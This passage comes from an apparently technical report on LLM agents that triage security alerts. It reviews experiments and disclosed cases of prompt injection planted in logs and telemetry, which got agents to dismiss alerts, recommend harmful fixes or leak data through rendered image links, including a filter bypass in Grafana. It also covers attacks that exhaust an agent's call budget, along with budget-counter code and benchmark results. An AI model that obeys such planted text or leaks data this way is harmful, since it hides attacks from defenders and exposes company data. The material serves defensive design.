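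Canale measured a simpler limit, under which the model may close an alert only if the alert's risk score is below 0.9 and the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9. Fixed code assigns the risk score before the model receives the alert. With no attacker text, the limit reduced the number of detected attacks that flash-lite left without any open alert from 17 of 39 to 11, but false positives rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. The limit also cut the persistent attacker's success rate from 56% to 30% against flash-lite and from 17% to 8% against Gemini 4.

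The risk score is the more reliable part of this rule, provided that attackers cannot easily lower it. The model writes the confidence figure itself, and it may mean little. The small models that Canale fine-tuned gave a confidence of 0.9 in every answer because all the training examples used that number, so every answer passed a confidence threshold of 0.9. Canale suggests calculating confidence separately from the model's written answer, for instance from the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, but did not test this.

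In the full system that Canale recommends, high-risk alerts go to analysts without a call to the model. Over three simulated periods, the system detected 127 attacks, of which 102 would have reached analysts regardless of the model's answers. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which left at least one alert open for each. The persistent attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. In two of the seven, the model closed the targeted alert, but the attack had also raised another alert that the attacker's text could not reach.

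Seven attempts are too few to show that the success rate is low. If one in three such attacks worked, all seven would still fail about 6% of the time. In three more simulations without this attacker, the model left four attacks with no open alert. The simulated company's logs and device ownership records were also complete, which Canale describes as best-case conditions.

Separating the model from the code adds no protection if the code merely copies the model's verdict into the SIEM. The result in Canale's system also depended on the code having its own information about risk, and on one attack often raising several alerts.

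### Getting data out without a write tool

A read-only agent may come across passwords, customer records or internal addresses in the logs it searches. Its credential controls what it can read but not where its answer goes. If planted text gets the model to include some of that data in its answer, the attacker still needs a way to receive it.

Many chat windows and dashboards unintentionally let a model send data out without calling a tool. They turn a web address in the model's answer into a link or load an image from it. An address can contain data, so when the browser loads the image, it sends that data to whoever runs the server at that address.

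Security researchers have demonstrated this kind of weakness in two products for reading monitoring data. The reports are by companies that look for such flaws, and they give no success rates. Tenable (2025) described an attack on Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud platform. The attacker plants text in the user agent line of a web request. The text takes effect when a defender asks the assistant to explain that log entry, or asks an innocent question that makes the assistant search the logs. The planted text stayed hidden unless the defender opened the full details. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that Tenable tested the attack on a mock victim. The abstract of the researcher's conference talk, *Read Between The Logs* (2025), lists phishing and the theft of data about cloud resources as possible results.

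According to Particle.news' *Google Patches 'Gemini Trifecta' Flaws Enabling Indirect Prompt Injection*, one of Google's fixes was to stop turning web addresses in log summaries into links. This closes one route for leaking data, even if planted text goes undetected and the model follows it.

A block on images from outside domains can have bugs. In CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, researchers at Noma Security describe getting the assistant in Grafana, a widely used program for displaying monitoring data, to disclose company data. Grafana already blocked images from outside domains, but SecurityWeek reports that a flaw in the code that checks image addresses let the researchers bypass this block. They also found a single keyword that got planted instructions past the model's own safeguards. Grafana fixed the weaknesses after Noma reported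 them. The companies disagree about how serious the problem was. Noma says the theft needed almost no action by the user, while Grafana, according to daily.dev's summary, says it needed a good deal and that the assistant warned the user.

A SOC can avoid much of this by displaying the agent's answers as plain text and blocking connections from the agent's machine to all but a few known addresses. Analysts lose clickable links, but this is a minor inconvenience. The designer should also check the search tools, because some read-only tools send their arguments outside the company. For example, a tool that looks up a domain name may send a query to a server run by the domain's owner, and the name itself can contain data. Limiting what the agent can read reduces the damage if any of these measures fails.

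### Advice that a person carries out

Some agents also recommend what to do next. The best evidence on manipulated advice comes from outage diagnosis, where Pasquini and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with three demonstration applications, two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker's requests caused enough errors to raise an alert, which started the agent. Those requests also left text in the telemetry that gave a plausible cause for the errors and a matching but harmful fix. The fix installed software from the attacker's source, returned a service to a version with known flaws, or weakened a security setting.

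Each of the 36 combinations ran five times. In 90% of the 180 trials, the agent's recommended fix matched the attacker's. A separate model judged whether the fixes matched, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 20 trials by hand. The more careful agent design with the newer model still gave the harmful advice 82% of the time. These agents could also run shell commands, but the experiment counted a harmful recommendation as a successful attack whether or not anything carried it out, so the result matters for read-only agents that give advice.

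The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the attacker's explanation. An analyst reading that report would see a correct internal detail that no outsider was supposed to know. But the experiment had no human reviewers, so the 90% is the rate of bad recommendations, not the rate at which engineers would have followed them, which is unknown.

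Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard prompt injection texts in the setting that had been easiest for their own method. All ten failed, as ordinary prompt injection had in the two triage experiments. In about half of the trials, the agent recognised an attack and proposed countermeasures. A SOC that tests its agent only with well-known injection phrases could easily conclude that the agent is safe.

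*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents that could run commands, using 32 attack texts placed in cloud logs. In the test's active condition, the models ran the planted command in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials. An instruction not to execute fixes brought most of them to zero, but Llama still ran the command 30% of the time. A read-only agent could not run these commands, but it could still recommend them to an analyst. One model in the experiment noticed an obviously malicious part of a planted command, removed it, and ran the rest. A command cleaned up this way would be more dangerous as advice, because an analyst would probably find it easier to believe.

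In the same experiment, Microsoft's commercial prompt injection filter detected one of the 32 texts and Google's detected none, although the filters caught the same texts when they were not in a log. Pasquini and colleagues also found that their false diagnoses consistently got past three detectors, which look for instructions rather than wrong explanations.

### Removing the text that outsiders can write

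Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a defence that works without recognising attacks. Before deployment, it sends requests containing a unique marker to every part of the application it can find, then searches the telemetry for the marker to identify the fields that outsiders can write. A language model drafts a template for each type of record, and the researchers advise engineers to check the templates by hand. When the agent requests telemetry, a program replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders such as `User#12`. The same user name always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still count how often a user appears. Human operators keep access to the original records.

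The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. With these templates in place, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agents did their diagnostic work about as well as before. The defence can still fail if the field search misses a field, if a record has no regular structure, or if the attacker can plant text somewhere other than the telemetry.

Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against SOC agents too. Their defence may not work as well there, because it assumes that text from users is of little help in diagnosing an outage, whereas in triage that text is often the evidence. If an alert reports a suspicious web request to the shop, the requested address may show whether someone tried to attack the database. An agent that receives `URL#16` in place of the address cannot tell. The designer could use fixed code to compare the address with known attack patterns and pass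 only the result to the agent, but the agent would then miss any pattern the code doesn't include.

Stripping works better for fields that rarely decide a case. For many login alerts, the agent needs to know whether two records have the same user agent, but doesn't need the text of it. Choosing those fields takes some work for each type of alert, and a wrong choice can hide an attack. Pandey and Bhujang's keyword filter keeps more of the evidence, but it removes only listed phrases, and a cover story may contain none of them.

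### A gate between the proposal and the action

A program that carries out the agent's advice can check each proposed action first. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, tested such checks for service incidents. Its design, the Guarded Incident Response Agent (GIRA), uses separate parts to propose and authorise tool calls. A gate with several layers can block a call, rewrite it (for example, as a trial run that changes nothing) or pass it to a person.

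The experiment consisted of 2,250 simulated runs across five incidents, four classes of injection and nine agent configurations. Without a gate, injected commands succeeded at a rate of 0.640. A gate that checked only the policy on permitted actions and the form of each call reduced the rate to 0.040. The injections that still succeeded were planted in tool output. The full gate, which also took account of possible injection, reduced the rate to 0.000. It also lowered the paper's measure of how much damage the agent's actions could do from 0.736 to 0.145. Resolving an incident took 4.7 steps with the full gate, compared with 2.4 for the unguarded agent.

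The experiment used a mock planner throughout instead of a language model. The planner is a program that proposes actions reproducibly, so it is reasonable to use it for comparing gates. But the rate of 0.640 depends on the planner's design, so it does not estimate how often a real model would follow planted text. The experiment also does not show whether a real model would rephrase a blocked call until it passed, give up on the incident, or believe a false diagnosis and propose a harmful action that the policy allows.

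Pandey and Bhujang measured how misleading a mock can be. The mock they wrote for their experiment, based on earlier published results, predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended model asked for a verdict. With the real model, the figure was 0%. Across all 48 combinations, the mock's predictions were off by an average of 22 to 30 percentage points, depending on the task.

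GIRA's count of zero also includes only tool calls that broke the policy. A triage agent that searches the permitted logs and then wrongly dismisses the alert would pass the same test, because it made no forbidden call. To cover that case, the gate would have to require authorisation for dismissals too.

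## How do call limits work, and what happens when one is reached?

A read-only agent can still search too much. It may repeat a failing search until someone notices, run up a large bill on one harmless alert, or slow down the SIEM. Designers prevent this with limits that the agent's program enforces. Some investigations will reach a limit before the model has given a verdict. Designers also have to decide what the program does with those alerts, because a careless choice can give attackers a way to hide attacks.

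### Steps, calls, seconds, tokens and dollars

*Backstage as an LLM agent*, a post from The Platform Log, presents the loop of an agent that helps engineers diagnose outages. The loop ends after 12 steps, 20 tool calls, 60 seconds, 30,000 tokens read and written, or 0.50 dollars, whichever comes first. A step is one call to the model plus the tool calls the model requests in its answer. The post explains the design but does not measure how well the limits work.

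Suppose a triage agent runs under these limits, its first prompt has 3,000 tokens, and each search result adds 500. The numbers are invented and leave out the tokens the model writes.

| Step | The model requests | Calls so far | Seconds so far | Tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records about one user | 1 | 5 | 3,000 |
| 2 | The user's activity on 8 machines | 9 | 12 | 6,500 |
| 3 | Searches for 12 addresses | 20, with one refused | 20 | 14,000 |

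The call limit ends this run at step 3 of 12, when the run has used less than half of its tokens and cost about four cents. If only the number of steps were limited, the model could have requested any number of searches in each step.

If the model had requested one search per step, the token limit would have ended the run after seven calls. The model rereads the whole conversation at every step, so the total number of tokens read grows faster than the number of steps. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this total. If the first prompt has P tokens and each result has T tokens, the model reads N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T tokens over N calls. For seven calls with a 3,000-token prompt and 500-token results, that is 7 × 3,000 + 21 × 500, or 31,500 tokens.

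These counts don't limit how long a search runs. A search over a year of logs might take ten minutes and still count as one call. The 60-second limit wouldn't stop it either, because The Platform Log's loop checks the clock only before it calls the model, so the search tool needs its own timeout. The loop checks tokens and dollars at the same point, so the last step can exceed those limits too. In the example with one search per step, the total after six steps is 25,500 tokens, which is still under the limit, so the program allows the seventh.

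The dollar limit has no effect at the post's default prices of 3 dollars per million tokens read and 15 dollars per million written. Even if the model wrote all 30,000 tokens, they would cost only 0.45 dollars, so the token limit always applies first. The dollar limit would start to matter if the team switched to a more expensive model. It also leaves out the cost of the tools. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates cost as the price of the tokens plus, for each tool, the number of calls times the price per call. A SOC whose SIEM charges by the amount of data searched would have to include that charge.

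A setting's name may not show what it counts. In *Automating Incident Triage with the Upstash Workflow Agents API*, Tokgöz builds an agent for service alerts with `maxSteps: 10`, which limits it to ten calls to the model. The program runs three searches before the agent starts, and the platform automatically retries failed tool calls, so the monitoring systems could receive many more than ten requests. Upstash sells the platform, and the post gives no measurements.

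Which limits a SOC needs depends on what it wants to protect. A step limit stops a model that keeps trying the same thing, and limits on tokens or dollars control spending. A time limit matters when an attack may be in progress and an analyst is waiting for the result. To protect the SIEM, the SOC has to limit how many searches run at once across all investigations, because fifty agents can overload it even if each stays within its own call limit.

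### A counter outside the model

The program has to count the calls, because a model can miscount or follow planted text that tells it to ignore the limit. This pseudocode counts parallel calls, retries and calls by sub-agents (agents that the first one starts), and applies limits across alerts.

```python
def reserve(alert_id, system):
    counters = [calls_for_alert[alert_id], calls_this_hour, calls_to[system]]
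    with lock:                                 # one reservation at a time
        if any(c.used >= c.limit for c in counters):
            return False                       # nothing is counted
        for c in counters:
            c.used += 1
        return True

def run_call(alert_id, call):
    if call.tool == "sub_agent":
        return run_agent(alert_id, call.task)  # same alert, same counters
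    for attempt in range(3):                   # every retry counts as a call
        if not reserve(alert_id, call.system):
            return LIMIT_REACHED
        result = execute(call, timeout=30)
        if not result.temporary_error:
            break
    return result

def run_agent(alert_id, task):
    messages = [task]
    while within_limits(alert_id):             # steps, seconds, tokens, dollars
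        reply = ask_model(messages)
        add_usage(alert_id, reply)
        if not reply.calls:
            return reply.answer
        results = run_in_parallel(run_call, alert_id, reply.calls)
        save_evidence(alert_id, results)
        if LIMIT_REACHED in results:
            return LIMIT_REACHED
        messages += [reply] + results
    return LIMIT_REACHED

def triage(alert):
    answer = run_agent(alert.id, alert.text)
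    if answer == LIMIT_REACHED:
        return on_exhaustion(alert)
    return answer
```

The program counts each call against the limit before running it. If it counted calls afterwards, a model with one call left could request ten at once, and all ten would pass the check. A lock makes the program count calls one at a time, but the searches still run in parallel.

Every retry needs its own reservation, because the SIEM may have to do the work again. Failed calls also have to count for security reasons. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests a defence with one attack that inserts up to four false timeout errors per task, and the tool never receives the requests. A program that counted only successful calls would miss all of these. Some client libraries also retry without notifying the program that uses them, so the designer has to turn off those retries or put the counter below the library, where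 it can count every request.

A sub-agent shares its counters with the agent that started it. If each sub-agent had its own 20 calls, an agent could get 100 more by starting five of them. Several sub-agents might still pass the token check at the same moment and together exceed the token limit. A stricter program would reserve the most tokens the next model call could use, then release the unused ones.

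The hourly counter and the counter for each system cover all alerts, so they belong in a database that every copy of the program shares. The count for each alert should be stored there too, so that a program that crashes and restarts doesn't begin that alert's count from zero again.

A designer can also save calls by not starting duplicate investigations, since monitoring software often sends the same alert repeatedly. Tokgöz derives each investigation's identifying number from the alert's fingerprint, which stays the same every time that alert fires, and the platform rejects a second investigation with the same number while the first is running. A security team would want to attach the repeated alert to the open investigation, though, because the new records may contain additional evidence.

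### Attacks that make an agent waste calls

The OWASP Foundation's list of risks for language model applications includes "Unbounded Consumption", which covers weaknesses that let someone exhaust a system's resources. Several controlled experiments from 2026, none involving alert triage, measured how much of a system's resources an attacker can make an agent consume.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered the text of tool servers so that an agent kept calling the same tool, with long arguments, before it received the result it needed. They tested six models on two sets of tool-use tasks. In the most extreme case, the model wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query instead of 87. The agents usually still got the right answer. For Llama 3.3 70B on one set of tasks, the attack worked and the agent still completed the task on 96.2% of queries, compared with a task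 success rate of 98.1% without the attack. Limiting the length of each model answer did not prevent the attack, because it spread the tokens over many answers.

A tool can make an agent waste calls even if everything it returns is true. *OverServe* (2026), by Yu, Mamo and colleagues, describes an attack in which a customer of an online service adds a status tool and asks the agent to confirm that background work has finished. Other activity on the service keeps creating new work, so the tool truthfully reports that the work is unfinished and the agent checks again. In all three repetitions, one task went from 5 calls to 200, using up its entire budget of 200 iterations, yet it still passed its checks. Something similar might happen by accident in a SOC if a prompt tells the agent to wait until all logs have arrived, because new logs keep arriving on a busy network.

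Zhang and colleagues found that the most expensive of 69 attack sessions with known prices cost $3.40, whereas the most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost $0.025. They then replayed 41 recorded attacks against limits on tokens, growth, calls and cost, and the limits stopped every attack at all three settings tested. But the middle setting allowed only five tool-using turns in a row, and it also interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows they tested, which needed 8 to 12 steps.

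In all three experiments, the attacker controlled a tool. A SOC that runs only its own search tools is less exposed, although many SOCs also query outside services about suspicious files and addresses. An attacker who can only write to the logs might still add so many records that searches slow down and return long results. These experiments don't show how well that would work.

A budget limits the damage from such attacks, but it also lets attackers make the agent unavailable. Zhang and colleagues point out that when spending is capped, an attack that runs up the bill makes the agent run out of money before it finishes its task. In triage, this leaves the alert without a verdict.

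### What to do with an unfinished investigation

When The Platform Log's agent reaches its call limit, the loop ends without giving the model another turn. The program returns whatever the agent has recorded so far and the reason it stopped. This is reasonable for an assistant whose user can see that the work is incomplete. A triage program needs an explicit rule for unfinished investigations, because code that checks for a verdict of "attack" and finds none might treat the alert as harmless.

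Suppose an agent reaches its call limit on 100 alerts in one day, and attacks caused 8 of those alerts. The table compares four rules for handling the 100 alerts. Its numbers are invented, on the assumption that a forced answer is less accurate than a finished investigation.

| When the budget runs out | Missed attacks | Alerts sent to analysts | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | 8 | 0 | None |
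| Escalate | 0 | 100 | None |
| Answer from the evidence so far | 3 | 25 | None |
| Grant another 20 calls, then escalate whatever is unfinished | 1 | 49 | Up to 2,000 |

In the third row, the model escalates 5 of the 8 attack alerts and 20 of the 92 benign ones. In the fourth row, 60 investigations finish in the second round. The model escalates 9 of those alerts but wrongly dismisses one attack. The other 40 alerts go to analysts.

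Dismissing an alert when the agent reaches its call limit looks best if the SOC measures only cost and workload, but it is also the rule an attacker would choose. An attacker who can make an investigation use up its calls no longer needs to make the activity look harmless. The alert is dismissed even if the agent has found signs of an attack and is still searching for proof. Tests on old alerts might not reveal this weakness, because nobody was trying to exhaust the agent's calls when those alerts were recorded.

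Escalation removes that reward, but an attacker who sets off 1,000 alerts that each take many calls to investigate could send analysts 1,000 unfinished cases, with the real attack among them. The program can reduce the load by combining alerts that share a source or a target into one case. It should still escalate that case, because otherwise the attacker would get the alerts dismissed by setting off more of them.

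The program can instead ask the model for a verdict based on what it has already found, but it must stop the searches early enough to leave time and tokens for the answer. *Thinking Before Thinking*, a 2026 paper on general problem solving, describes a system that updates the model on its usage after every tenth of the budget, then instructs it to finish with its best answer so far. If the model doesn't, the system submits the latest draft, which may not be the one the model would have chosen. In triage, that draft could be an early guess that the alert is benign. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) gives code more control, with an instruction at each turn that either requires a search or forbids one and requires an answer.

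If an agent has to answer when its budget runs out, the quality of its answer depends on the searches it has already made. An attacker could plant an innocent explanation where the agent will find it first, and rely on the budget running out before the agent reaches the evidence against it. AIDA, a triage agent covered in the next section, must give its decision when its budget ends. A safer version of this rule would accept an escalation from the model immediately, but accept a dismissal only if fixed code confirms that certain required searches ran and succeeded. For a suspicious login, these might include searches for failed logins and for what the account did afterwards. The program would escalate any alert if those searches were incomplete.

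Granting another round helps with cases that need only a few more searches. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this on 24 legitimate workflows with one model, Mistral Small 4. With a fixed limit of $0.10, the agent completed 13 workflows. It completed 22 under a policy that also started at $0.10 but released more money, up to a total of $0.16, when code verified that the agent had reached a milestone. The average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113. The comparison did not include a fixed limit of $0.16, so the larger total might explain much of the gain.

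The policy ignored claims of progress from the model or a tool. A triage program should do the same, because planted text could otherwise make the model request more calls indefinitely. But progress is harder to verify in triage than in a workflow with known milestones. Code can check whether a search returned records about a machine the agent had not examined, but not whether those records bring the agent closer to the right verdict. An attacker could also create many new records for the agent to examine. The number of extra rounds therefore needs a fixed maximum, such as the limit of two rounds in total that Eilertsen and colleagues used, and the designer still needs a rule for alerts that reach it.

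The same choice arises when the budget for the whole SOC runs out. If the program dismisses every alert for the rest of the hour, an attacker can use up the budget with noise and then begin the real attack. If it escalates them all, analysts may receive hundreds at once. The designer could reserve part of the hourly budget for severe alerts and hold the others until the next hour. Holding them delays the response to any real attack among them but keeps the alerts open.

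### Whether models keep to a budget

Judging by tests on tasks outside security, models respond unreliably to being told how many calls they have, so telling them may not prevent most unfinished investigations.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 questions and a total budget of 10,000 dollars for tool calls. They told the models the price of a call and varied it. At 50 dollars a call, the budget covered searches for 200 of the questions. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they systematically exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept to it most closely, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 3 27B often exceeded it even at prices above 50 dollars. When the prompt only implied the limit, every model failed to keep to it. The study names only open models as overspending, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5, which was also part of the study, would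 have done better.

A call limit shared across 500 questions is more like an hourly limit across alerts than a limit on one investigation. The models also chose poorly which questions to use their calls on, which is a problem under a shared limit. When Wu and colleagues forced GPT-OSS-120B to search the web, 44% of the answers that had needed help improved, but 32% of the answers that had been good without a search got worse. They then used a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether it needed help. Code gave the limited calls to the questions with the highest predicted need, which generally led to better results than letting the model choose. This method hasn't been tested on alerts, and it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an API usually don't provide.

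Liu and colleagues studied limits on a single task. Their goal is to find the agent design π that gives the highest expected accuracy without exceeding a separate limit for each tool:

maximise E[1{ŷ(x) = y(x)}] subject to cᵢ(x; π) ≤ bᵢ for every tool i and every question x

Here ŷ(x) is the agent's answer to question x and y(x) is the correct one. The expression in braces is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so its average E is the accuracy. The agent makes cᵢ calls to tool i and may make at most bᵢ. For triage, a designer would have to change the goal, because accuracy gives a missed attack the same weight as an unnecessary escalation.

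Researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require searching the web. The agent had one tool to search and one to open pages. In one version, the program added a note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining.

| Limit per tool | Running display | Accuracy | Average searches | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2 cents |
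| 100 calls | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 calls | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8 cents |

With the display, the agent did about as well with a limit of 10 calls per tool as it had with 100 and no display, and it cost less to run. It made slightly more searches and opened more pages than the agent with the same limit but no display, which suggests that the agent without the display was sometimes stopping early with calls left. The differences are small, and a current model might benefit less from the display than this one, which dates from 2025. But the display is easy to add, and the program has to keep the count anyway.

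Newer models are still poor at judging how much more of their budget they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on puzzles, web questions, programming tasks and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model and asked it at every turn to give a range for how much more it would need, or to say that the task had become impossible. On all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated the amount more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

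The warnings were late but still useful. Stopping as soon as a model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, but it would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A triage program could use such a warning to escalate an alert early and save the remaining calls. If the warning was wrong, an analyst would look at an alert that the agent could have resolved. The program shouldn't dismiss an alert because of a warning, for the same reason it shouldn't dismiss one when the budget runs out.

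A designer can also weigh the cost of tools before the agent makes its first call. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a small program to decide how far to go down a list of tools ranked by how relevant they seem to a task. During training, a set of tools earns 1 point if it contains everything the task requires and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty for each tool's cost. At each point in the list, the program learns whether stopping there would score at least as well as continuing to the best later point. The comparison has to extend beyond the next tool because adding one required tool earns nothing while another is still missing.

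In a live test on simulated customer service for a shop, this method reduced the average number of tools for looking up information from 7 to 4.4 (37%), and the agent completed about as many tasks. The method fixes the set of tools before any of them returns a result, so it doesn't decide when the agent should stop calling them. It also learned from tasks whose required tools were already known. A SOC would have to work out which tools its past investigations required, and a tool that none of them required may be the one that reveals a new kind of attack.

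## How many calls does an investigation need?

The limit of 20 calls in the last section was invented. To choose a real one, a designer would ideally have a test that ran the same triage agent under several limits and counted the missed attacks. The most detailed experiment on triage, by Tsegai and colleagues, gave different limits to different agent designs, so it can't separate the effect of the limit from that of the design. Other experiments changed only the limit, but their agents answered questions instead of triaging alerts. The evidence suggests that a very low limit does harm, and that above that level, missed attacks depend more on how the agent uses its calls than on how many it has.

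### A test on replayed telemetry

Tsegai and colleagues built their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, from a public dataset of company telemetry whose creators had marked the events that belonged to an attack. They replayed four days of logs in their original order into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose rules raised alerts. They labeled an alert as an attack if it matched a marked event and as benign otherwise. The agents could not see these labels.

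The main sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Each investigation started with one alert and no other evidence. The agent had the four search operations and the host name lookup described in the first section, and it had to decide what to search for and when to stop. The benchmark recorded failed searches separately from searches that ran correctly and found nothing.

### Five designs with five limits

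The experiment compared five common ways of organising an agent, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Direct-Prompt reads the alert, makes a few calls and decides in one pass. ReAct chooses each call after reading the previous result. Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times, with more randomness in the model's output, and takes the majority verdict. Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes questions to check its verdict, answers them and then revises the verdict.

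Each design triaged every alert once. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Some of the counts are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Design | Call limit | Missed attack alerts (of 225) | Escalated benign alerts (of 1,022) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 3 | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | 5 | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Refine | 7 | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 0.550 |
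| CoVe | 10 | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 0.371 |
| Self-Consistency | 3 runs of 5 | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 0.622 |

Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The design with the lowest limit did best and also used the fewest tokens, 5,075 per alert compared with 33,438 for CoVe.

The experiment doesn't show that fewer calls are better. Every design averaged fewer calls than its limit allowed. Some investigations may still have hit the limit, but the agents must often have stopped on their own before reaching it.

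The designs also differed in what they did after searching. CoVe and Self-Refine reviewed their verdicts, which lowered CoVe's F1 score from 0.669 to 0.371 and Self-Refine's from 0.665 to 0.550. CoVe's review corrected 25 wrong verdicts but changed 132 correct ones to wrong, while Self-Refine's corrected 16 and made 79 wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine changed its verdict, it had found no new records and only reinterpreted the ones it had. Most of the gap between CoVe and Direct-Prompt therefore came from the review, and a lower call limit would not necessarily have closed it.

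Direct-Prompt and ReAct make a fairer comparison because neither has a review step, but they still differ in how they choose their searches. To measure the effect of the limit, the researchers would have had to run one of them with several limits, such as 3, 5, 10 and 20 calls.

### When the searches find nothing

ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

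ReAct missed 25 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt, and the whole difference came from investigations that found no records. These rates imply that ReAct found no records for 70 attack alerts and dismissed 69 of them, while Direct-Prompt found none for 55 and dismissed 44. When investigations did find records, each design missed 47 attack alerts.

Finding no records gave an agent almost no evidence that an alert was benign. Across the five designs, agents dismissed alerts 1,148 times after finding no records. In 211 of those cases (18%), the alert came from an attack, the same share as in the full sample. When at least one search had returned records, only about 9% of dismissals were wrong.

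A SOC could easily overlook this weakness. If attacks caused 1% of its alerts and empty results were just as uninformative there, about 99% of these dismissals would be correct.

An empty result rules out only what the search asked for. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, give an example from their own benchmark, in which agents answer questions by searching security logs. GPT-4o searched for sign-ins from a suspicious address at the exact second mentioned in the question and found none. It then searched the whole day and found the sign-in. On this benchmark, models with higher scores tended to get more empty results, perhaps because they wrote more searches that ran without errors. Empty results are therefore a normal part of competent searching, as long as the agent does something sensible next. (A search can also come back empty because the monitoring tools never recorded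 the activity, which a later section covers.)

If an agent treats each empty result as a sign that the alert is benign, extra calls could even make it miss more attacks. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Part of this difference may come from the alerts themselves, since an isolated event leaves less to find. But the attacks were not impossible to detect. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five designs, and only three of the 225 had a log line identical to one from benign activity. Five designs together will catch more attacks than one just by chance, so these figures don't show how many a single better agent would find.

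An agent should also need more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, because a dismissal ends the review, but none of the five designs required this. All five made roughly as many calls before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and four of the five made fewer searches that returned records before a dismissal. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 such searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Some difference is natural, because an agent that finds signs of an attack must have found records.

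### How AIDA investigates an alert

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) in response to these findings. It has three language model agents (the Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge) and an ordinary program, the Executor. All four work from a shared ledger. They can add entries to it but can't change earlier ones.

The Strategist reads the alert and requests searches. The Executor runs each search and enters the result in the ledger as a set of records, an empty result or a failed call. The Strategist can stop searching once it judges the evidence sufficient. After five calls, the program stops accepting searches, and the Strategist has to propose a verdict from the evidence it has. The proposal contains a label of attack or benign, citations to ledger entries and a confidence level.

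The Adversary then receives the alert, the proposal and the evidence. It doesn't see the Strategist's reasoning, which should make it less likely to repeat the same mistake. It checks whether the facts in the proposal appear in the ledger. It can't run searches itself, but it can object that the evidence contradicts the proposal or that a specific piece of missing evidence could change the verdict.

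Finally, the Judge weighs the proposal and the objection against the evidence. It can give a verdict, or it can name the missing evidence and ask for another round, which gives the Strategist five more calls. The Judge must give a verdict in the third round, so an alert can receive at most 15 calls. Because that verdict is forced, AIDA can dismiss an alert even when the Judge would otherwise have asked for more evidence.

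The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity before it escalates an alert. A dismissal requires a benign explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation, and a lack of related events is not enough on its own. The program enforces the call limits and the order of the steps, but not these standards.

In the mail login example from the first section, the Strategist proposed escalating the alert, the Adversary objected, and the Judge dismissed the alert in the first round.

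### Fewer missed attacks from five calls

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 benign ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that came from attacks. An average investigation took 4.3 calls and 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.109, roughly the same as CoVe.

With GPT-4.1, every investigation ended in the first round, so AIDA never used its second and third sets of calls. In practice it had the same five-call limit as ReAct, but it missed 7 attack alerts while ReAct missed 116, so a higher limit can't explain the improvement.

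AIDA made more calls before dismissing an alert (4.79 on average) than before escalating one (2.27). Since no round allows more than five calls, at least 79% of the dismissals must have used all five, unless retries raised the average. The limit may therefore have cut some of these investigations short. Tsegai and colleagues did not test whether eight or ten calls would have changed any verdicts.

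An empty result was still a sign that AIDA might dismiss a real attack. Only ten of its 225 attack investigations had an empty result, compared with at least 97 for each of the other designs, but AIDA dismissed four of those ten alerts and only three of the other 215.

The debate between the agents reduced false alarms from 43 to 12 but did not catch any more attacks. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals, and all 31 were to escalate benign alerts. The seven attack alerts missed after the debate were therefore the same seven that the Strategist had missed before it.

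A smaller experiment removed one or more agents and tested the rest on 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The counts again follow from the published rates.

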